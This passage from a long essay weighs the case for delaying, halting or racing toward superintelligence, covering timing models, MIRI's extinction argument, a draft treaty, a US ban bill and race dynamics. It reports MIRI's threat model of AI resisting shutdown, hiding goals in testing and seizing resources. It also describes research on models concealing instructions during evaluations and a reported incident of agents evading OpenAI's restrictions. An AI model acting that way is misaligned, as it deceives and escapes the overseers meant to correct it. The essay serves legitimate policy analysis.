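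Binder's 2021 timing model gives a general rule. Let λ be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and let P₀ (the risk of launching today) and k (the speed of safety progress) mean the same as in Bostrom's life-expectancy model. If humanity launches at time t, its chance of a good outcome is

e^(−λt) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))

This is greatest when the launch risk has fallen to λ/(λ + k). The rule resembles Bostrom's, but λ is the chance that everyone dies in a given year, which is far smaller than the chance that a particular person does. That is why the impersonal view usually recommends a longer wait. If the launch risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1, the results are:

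| Other extinction risk per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 74 years | 0.03% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| 10% | none | 50% | 50% |

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The selfish actors he worries about could be governments, since a government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war will use a higher yearly risk (λ) than humanity as a whole should. He infers that publishing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 5%, a government whose own yearly risk is 1% would now go ahead, although humanity, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, would do better to wait until the launch risk fell to 1%.

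The waits in the table also depend on k staying at 0.1 while developers hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a common reason to doubt this. If safety research speeds up when stronger AI is available, as Bostrom also expects, a freeze on AI would slow that research. If k fell to 0.001 and the other risks came to 0.1% a year, the best wait in Binder's model would drop from 39 years to zero.

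For the same reason, a pause might achieve more if it came later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer who can pause for safety research early or late, and adds that findings from a late pause have less time to go out of date. In one version of the model, half of what researchers know stops being useful each time capability rises by one unit. But a developer who waits for better research conditions faces the earlier risks unprotected.

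Delay can also make AI itself more dangerous. If chips keep getting cheaper while the leading companies hold back, more groups will be able to afford a superintelligence when the delay ends, and McAleese expects small teams to spend less on safety. He would rather slow hardware progress as well. He considers building superintelligence before other dangerous inventions so that it can help with them, but objects that this leaves less time for alignment research. He prefers to hold back dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, while speeding up protective ones such as vaccines, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. This would take a great deal of international cooperation, but if it worked, people would have some protection against home-made plagues while AI was delayed.

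All of this relies on Ord's estimates of the other dangers, which are educated guesses. *Superintelligence 27* presents Kenzi Amodei's argument that they could be far too low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading between them, so some step on the way from a lifeless planet to a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. The cause is probably pandemics, wars or something nobody has thought of rather than runaway AI, because an AI that took over its home planet and then spread through space would be as visible as a spacefaring civilisation.

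Commenters replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. The hard step may also be behind us, for instance in the origin of life, and if so, the absence of visible alien civilizations would not be evidence about our future. The argument is a reason to be less certain that λ is small, but it does not provide another number for the table.

### Bostrom's argument for very long delays

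*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to be a reason to settle space as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

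Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small part from the start of humanity's future, while extinction removes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

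Humanity can trade delay for lower AI risk only if it can wait safely. At 0.003% a year, the ordinary state risks would add up to one percentage point in about 300 years, or in only about 12 years if risks from new technologies are included. A delay of ten million years would be fatal unless people found some other way to make the world almost perfectly safe. The argument strongly supports postponing AI by a decade if that removes several percentage points of risk, but it supports hurrying just as strongly if delay raises the total risk. It does not support giving up AI for good, because a permanent ban might limit humanity's prospects forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

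He also saw in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads elsewhere, to the trade-off that his 2026 paper works out in numbers.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, uses the same reasoning against people who want to accelerate AI for the sake of a cosmic future. It argues that humanity might lose a galaxy by delaying a year, but would lose the whole cosmos by going extinct. It recommends developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century.

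They are right that a year's delay does little harm, but their standard is too strict if other dangers are at all serious. In Binder's case with an outside risk of 0.1% a year, it is best to launch once the risk from launching falls to 1%. Reducing that risk to 0.001% at the same rate of progress would take another 69 years. Over that time the outside dangers would have a nearly 7% chance of destroying humanity, which is much larger than the 1% risk that waiting would remove.

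### Growth and the time of perils

Economists have a different argument against stagnation. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) suggests that we may be living in a "time of perils", when our technology is advanced enough to destroy us but we are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall as we get richer, a pattern called a Kuznets curve after the economist who proposed it for inequality. If that is right, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period.

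Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the simplest case, in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing at a level where the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Stopping forever at any level where the risk is above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Humanity has a long future only if the risk eventually falls towards zero, and in that case faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level.

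They then add a government that can sacrifice consumption for safety. Let A be the most that people could consume with current technology and x the fraction they allow themselves. Consumption is C = A × x, and the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β, with β greater than α and α greater than zero

More technology makes life riskier if x stays the same. But if people hold their consumption at a fixed level C while technology improves, x is C/A and the risk is proportional to A^(α−β) × C^β, which falls as A grows. People will accept this restraint once they are rich, because extra consumption means little to them and they have more to lose by dying. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the risk falls so fast that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

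A modest acceleration of technology improves humanity's chance of survival only slightly. In one simulation, humanity starts with a yearly risk of 0.1% and a 65% chance of long-run survival. Suddenly jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain comes only from avoiding the risk people would have faced during the ten skipped years.

The argument applies less to superintelligence than it may appear to. In the model all technologies speed up together, while a race to build AI speeds up only one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace and accelerating everything else lowers the chance of survival to zero. They also show that the result changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with them, and most people think of the first superintelligence as a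 danger of that kind. If each invention carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, speed doesn't change the total risk unless policy changes too, and stopping altogether is the safest path. If doing everything at once makes each invention more dangerous, going faster can raise the total risk.

Their model also assumes that the government responds sensibly to risk, which real governments may not do. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that getting rich does not remove this fear. The forum post *Summary* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version because its risk comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model, in which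 risk rises directly with technology, avoids this problem. The later model doesn't resolve the commenter's objection, because rivals who fear one another may refuse to set x below one however rich they are.

In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all technology, but someone who wants to stop only superintelligence can accept it and ask for more vaccines, better pathogen detection and faster growth in everything else.

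### Jones on growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for getting richer. In the simpler of his two models, he assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in recent American history, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He admits that he made the 1% up. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off, and keeps the higher income afterwards.

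Humanity should keep using AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, humanity should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that much cancels out a 10% rise in consumption.

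How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and there has been a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, for either value of γ.

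The results differ because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. For γ = 2, the formula Jones uses gives an average American today a well-being of 6, where death is 0, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Most people with comfortable lives would hesitate to risk them for a gain of one-sixth.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted, which better resembles the launch of a superintelligence. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept if AI brings either 10% growth or, at the extreme, immediate infinite consumption.

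| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does. If there were no economic growth without AI, the ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the justified risk to 7.1%. Halving the death rate would justify far more risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra cars do. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are measured "in the same units".

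Greater concern for future generations makes society more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% in the second. Part of the reason for the rise is that Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster forever. In a simpler example, he instead keeps the number of births per year constant and has AI double lifespans from 100 years to 200. A utilitarian who gave all generations equal weight would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

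These limits apply only to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones says that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further. When the future counts for a lot, waiting loses little of its value. In the case where he finds a limit of 91.2%, a ten-year delay would lose only about 5% of the value at stake, so it would be worth waiting if the research lowered the risk from 50% to 47%. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post, extends Jones's model to include the option of a pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the post's code, and the corrected results show that pausing is best in some of the cases.

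Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple model, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that people who disagree might want lower limits.

### Whether superintelligence would remove the other dangers

All the arguments for haste depend on the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would do what people hope. McAleese and Binder both treat its arrival as the end of existential risk. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a September 2025 draft from Stellenbosch University, challenges this optimism, especially about climate change. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued for building AI data centres at full speed because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". The draft argues that we have no good reason to expect a superintelligence that would repair the damage in time.

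One of its arguments is that there may be no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could be far ahead, since bats, bees and people are good at different things. A system that excelled at everything might need too much computing power and time to help with an urgent problem. A more limited system could work faster but might lack the ability the problem requires. The draft also expresses doubt that current methods will lead even to human-level AI, but this part looks dated given how far AI has since advanced in mathematics and research.

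The argument about cooperation in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* has lasted better. Poverty and climate change persist largely because many people and governments follow their own short-term interests. The paper points out that there may be no solution, even for a superintelligent AI to find, that works, is acceptable to the people it affects and arrives soon enough at a reasonable cost. This is too pessimistic about climate change, where cheaper clean energy would reduce the need for sacrifices. Ord's figures also suggest that climate change is a small part of the existential risk, so it was never the best reason to hurry to build AI.

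The objection matters more for war and pandemics than for asteroids. Deflecting an asteroid is an engineering problem, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at it. Preventing nuclear war means getting governments that distrust each other to give up weapons or accept inspections, and they could ignore a superintelligence's advice, however good. A superintelligence might design vaccines within hours of an outbreak, but stopping every small group that wants to make a pathogen could require watching everyone. McAleese says the world might need universal surveillance and much better global coordination. A superintelligence could carry out the surveillance, but whoever commanded it would have enormous power over everybody else.

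If AI removed only half of the other dangers, a year's delay would add only half as much risk as McAleese and Binder assume, because humanity would face the rest even with AI.

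## The case for stopping

Bostrom, Binder and McAleese treat the danger of launching superintelligence as a risk that people can trade off against others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks that a launch with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *The Problem* (February 2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

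### MIRI's argument

MIRI's argument starts with the claim that AI will not stall at the human level. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is an easy case, because a program can play against itself endlessly and always learns who won, while a new medicine takes years to test. But the argument requires only that AI will not stay level with the best human scientists for long.

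The next claim is that a superintelligence will pursue goals, meaning it will keep steering events towards a particular outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but keeps playing to win. MIRI thinks that any AI able to finish a long project in an unpredictable world must work in much the same way. People could then become obstacles, because the system would be less likely to achieve its original goal if engineers shut it down or changed that goal. A capable system therefore has a reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct.

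MIRI argues that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI any particular goal, including the goal of working persistently while accepting correction. Developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly, by adjusting billions of parameters until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave us a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving that end once people invented junk food. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between what training selects for and the goal it produces a failure of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue.

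Like Häggström, MIRI doubts that testing would reveal the problem, since an AI could behave well until it was able to seize power. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model with secret instructions could keep them hidden during evaluations, although it was still bad at judging when to lie. Ordinary use gives more reassuring evidence, since Barak observed that current models mostly go wrong in ways related to their task. But if MIRI is right, good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. MIRI's claim is therefore hard to refute, and hard to confirm in time to act on it.

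When MIRI reposted *The Problem* on LessWrong, a commenter guessed that a takeover would be three times less likely if developers had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before it became clearly superintelligent. Researchers could use such AI to speed up work on alignment, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that this would be enough. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Researchers would also need good reason to trust the help they got.

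The last step is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill us, even if it had nothing against us. More energy and materials would help it reach almost any goal, but people need them too, and people might also get in its way by building a rival AI. Even if it ignored us, the waste heat from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable. Harris pictured a sped-up research team, while MIRI imagines at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than we do. Experiments would slow them down, but they could plan carefully and run only a few, as designers of space probes do. MIRI also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would keep us as trading partners because even a superior party can gain from trade, arguing that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

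For all four steps together to be 90% likely, each would have to be about 97% likely on average, given the steps before it. That is a lot of confidence to have about machines nobody has built. If each step were 80% likely, the risk would be 41%. But people can support a halt without accepting MIRI's figure. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks.

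The size of the risk explains much of the disagreement with Bostrom. In his basic life-expectancy model, if the starting risk is 95%, the best wait is about 16 years when k, the speed of safety progress, is 0.1, and about 22 years when k is 0.05. If the starting risk is 10%, launching at once is best for either value of k. Someone who wants to stop because of a 10% risk therefore has to care about more than the life expectancy of people now alive. In Binder's model, which counts only humanity's survival, the best wait at that risk would be 23 years if k is 0.1 and other dangers total 0.1% a year.

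### The answer to the charge that refusal kills

Bostrom argues that people will die for lack of cures if nobody builds superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that delay would mean more deaths only if superintelligence did not kill the same people. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds. But they reject the choice between gambling now and giving up the benefits forever, because humanity could take the time to build such minds properly.

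Like Häggström, they also object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families and countrymen in severe danger for the chance of a cure, or asked the families whether they agree.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the sick have better prospects without superintelligence. Doctors can develop gene therapies, which correct or replace faulty genes, and cancer vaccines, which prompt the immune system to attack tumours. Narrow AI, built for a particular scientific task, could speed up this research. For people who will die before cures arrive, Yudkowsky recommends preserving their brains until medicine can revive them.

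Gene therapies and cancer vaccines would help some patients, but they mostly treat particular diseases, while Bostrom's numbers depend on a cure for ageing. Nobody has revived a preserved brain. Yudkowsky argues that any AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely revive one, but if no weaker AI could, the people preserved would have to wait for the ban to end. If superintelligence is as deadly as he thinks, even a small chance of revival is better than launching it. If the risk is nearer 10%, an old person who cares only about survival might reasonably prefer the launch.

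### How a halt would work

A halt would have to stop dangerous research without stopping the medical research that Yudkowsky and Soares want to speed up. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that tries to do this. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. The treaty would limit AI mainly by how much computation is used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

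| Arithmetic operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, which is above the treaty's limit, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat that training. People could keep using existing models. The technical body could also exempt medical systems, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe, even above the limit.

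To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. Smaller clusters could stay where they were, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training a model requires much faster connections than running one.

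Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability each year to a third of what it was. After five years at that rate, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one that the treaty prohibits today. The treaty therefore also bans research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while allowing work on specific applications such as drug discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes such monitoring more practical. But inspectors might never find a few people pursuing an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

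The rules for inspecting suspected secret sites have a bigger gap. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council has agreed to the visit. As long as the United States and China are the only members, either can veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and the treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers.

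Member states would enforce the treaty themselves. They would normally begin with sanctions, but could then sabotage computer systems, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the threat was gone. They could take the same measures against countries that never joined. These measures might deter a small state, but an attack on data centres in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so neither country could easily threaten the other with such an attack.

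In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not do much to advance AI research. METR has since attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. A treaty signed now might therefore have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign, and they propose starting with transparency measures. MIRI similarly asks governments to create an "off switch" before deciding whether to use it. Governments would locate the relevant chips, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and settle who could order a shutdown. The off switch would also help with smaller accidents, such as malfunctioning AI systems that flood the internet with traffic.

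### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

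Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident that became public in July. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident fits MIRI's prediction that capable systems will treat restrictions as obstacles, though getting round a restriction falls far short of taking over the world.

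Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include what most people call AGI. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

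The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. As Scher and colleagues note, current models sometimes lie to their users, so a court could read this ban as covering products already on sale. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

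The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

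### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. Several are political. For instance, if a campaign failed and no catastrophe followed, people might ignore later warnings. Others would make AI more dangerous or leave the world less free.

One danger is that the work would move to less scrupulous companies, uncooperative countries or secret laboratories. The American bill tells the government to seek an international agreement, but it would be vulnerable to this if it passed without one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose denying chips to countries outside the treaty, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company,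 TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

A treaty member could also cheat. MIRI replies that a cheater would gain nothing, because a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. That argument will deter only leaders who believe it. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. Scher and colleagues concede that governments might one day have to choose between letting a secret project succeed and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

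A pause with an exemption for national security could be worse than no pause. Civilian companies would stop, while the armed forces carried on with less outside scrutiny and more interest in weapons. A few officials might then control the only advanced AI in the country, and could use it to stage a coup. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by covering military sites too. Bostrom agrees that a verified international ban might avoid the problem. But the treaty allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, so they would rely more on automated checks where a government could most easily hide something.

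Progress could also build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. If companies may not train larger models but can still buy chips and improve their algorithms, they will be able to train a far more powerful model as soon as the pause ends. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and at that rate three years of work would make the same chips 27 times as effective. Society would have had no experience with the models in between. Bostrom warns that, in the extreme case, a pause might last until people could build superintelligence on home computers, when no government could control it.

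The treaty meets this objection better than the bill does. It restricts research that would make chips and algorithms more efficient, and its Executive Council can cap the number of AI chips made each year. Sanders and Casar mention no such cap in their summary of the bill. Even the treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government that broke it might be able to build superintelligence quickly.

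The stricter the controls, however, the more easily a government could abuse them. Officials who can track computers, question scientists and punish them for publishing could turn those powers on political opponents. If the controls applied everywhere, dissidents could not escape them by moving abroad. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. They would limit the inspectors' powers to AI and have several countries supervise the inspectors. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed. If alignment is likely to fail, as MIRI believes, the stronger argument is that even an oppressive inspection system would be better than extinction.

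Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares launching to getting into cold water, where a swimmer can sincerely intend to go in but keep putting it off. Whoever is in charge at any given time may also be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety research, even as older people die. Competition would normally end such delays, but a worldwide ban would remove it. Bostrom thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

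Scher and colleagues want the halt to end eventually, perhaps after decades. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. But by MIRI's own reasoning, success with weaker systems is poor evidence about a superintelligence, so it is hard to see what would convince the researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses might solve alignment, an approach that would take at least a generation.

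Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear that it would be too short. They would rather start with a treaty of unlimited duration and let leaders relax it later, though their draft would require both the United States and China to agree first. Under the draft, a country that left would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

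## The case that a careful developer should stay ahead

Without a treaty, a company that stops building AI removes only itself from the race. If the developers who worry most about superintelligence are also the most likely to stop, the work passes to people who worry less. Some people conclude that a careful developer should keep building and try to lead, because a leader can spend time on precautions that a company struggling to catch up would have to skip.

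Whether a careful developer reduces the risk by staying in the race depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its presence makes them hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that a reckless company's superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and a careful company's 30%. If competition from the careful company makes its rivals hurry, raising their risk to 55%, the careful company still lowers the overall risk by staying in if it has more than a 20% chance of winning. If the pressure also raises its own risk to 45%, it needs more than a 50% chance.

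### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

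µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 0.5, the most skilled team loses if it takes every precaution and the least skilled team takes none. When µ is 10, skipping precautions rarely determines who wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

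If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all choose the same s. Now let one team trim its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at

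s = µ/(e × n)

or stay at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and so run a 60% risk of disaster. Extra rivals make everyone more reckless because a team that expects to win one race in five seldom pays for its own carelessness, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

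Knowledge of rivals can also make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be without losing its lead. If the gap in capability between them is Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and this is worth the danger only if the leader's own level is above Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is wide enough. When a rival is just behind, the leader takes almost no precautions. If neither team knew the capabilities, neither would know that the race was close.

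For µ = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, a larger field can be safer if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Under those conditions weak teams take risks while strong ones are careful, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

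The formula s = Δ/e supports keeping a careful developer in the lead, because a bigger lead (Δ) allows more precautions (s) at a given level of enmity (e). But it doesn't always favor the leader staying in the race. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.4, and enmity is 1. If the leader stays, the risk of disaster is 70%. If it withdraws, the risk rises to 90%, because the other two teams are so close. But if the capabilities are 1.8, 1.7 and 1.2, the leader's withdrawal lowers the risk from 90% to 50%, because the new leader is further ahead of its nearest rival. A newcomer usually increases the risk. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so a careful company that joins the race tends to shrink the lead, whichever team ends up ahead.

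All the teams in this model have the same preferences, so one takes more precautions than another only because of its position in the race. Armstrong and colleagues note that they also leave out differences in enmity between teams, vague information about capabilities and uncertainty about how safe a system is. Teams in the model cannot win customers by being reliable, or publish a safety technique that protects everyone. These omissions matter for Anthropic, which says it wants to make companies compete on safety.

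### Amodei's case for continuing

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his reasons for continuing to develop AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay is about what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system might be only one or two years away.

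Amodei nevertheless called stopping AI development, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, rivals would build it almost as soon. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

His alternative is to deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would delay the autocracies by a few years, which democracies could use to build more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain the companies inside the democracies. Anthropic makes the same case in two scenarios for 2028, in which America's main task is to avoid wasting its lead in computing power.

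The argument's weak point is its claim that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. That claim explains why one company's abstention would achieve little, but it also means that no single company has much of a lead to give up. The buffer therefore has to come from chip controls, and Amodei says that American policymakers have largely rejected what he proposed. His pessimism about enforcing a halt is also hard to reconcile with his confidence in those controls. The controls work because very few factories can make the best chips, and that bottleneck would also help inspectors enforce a halt. He could reply that a treaty would need China's consent, which export controls do not.

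In January Amodei wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he thought the evidence had arrived.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

Early that month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was describing the mechanism in the race model, and he had worked at a company with a reputation for care. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that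 the company had no plan yet.

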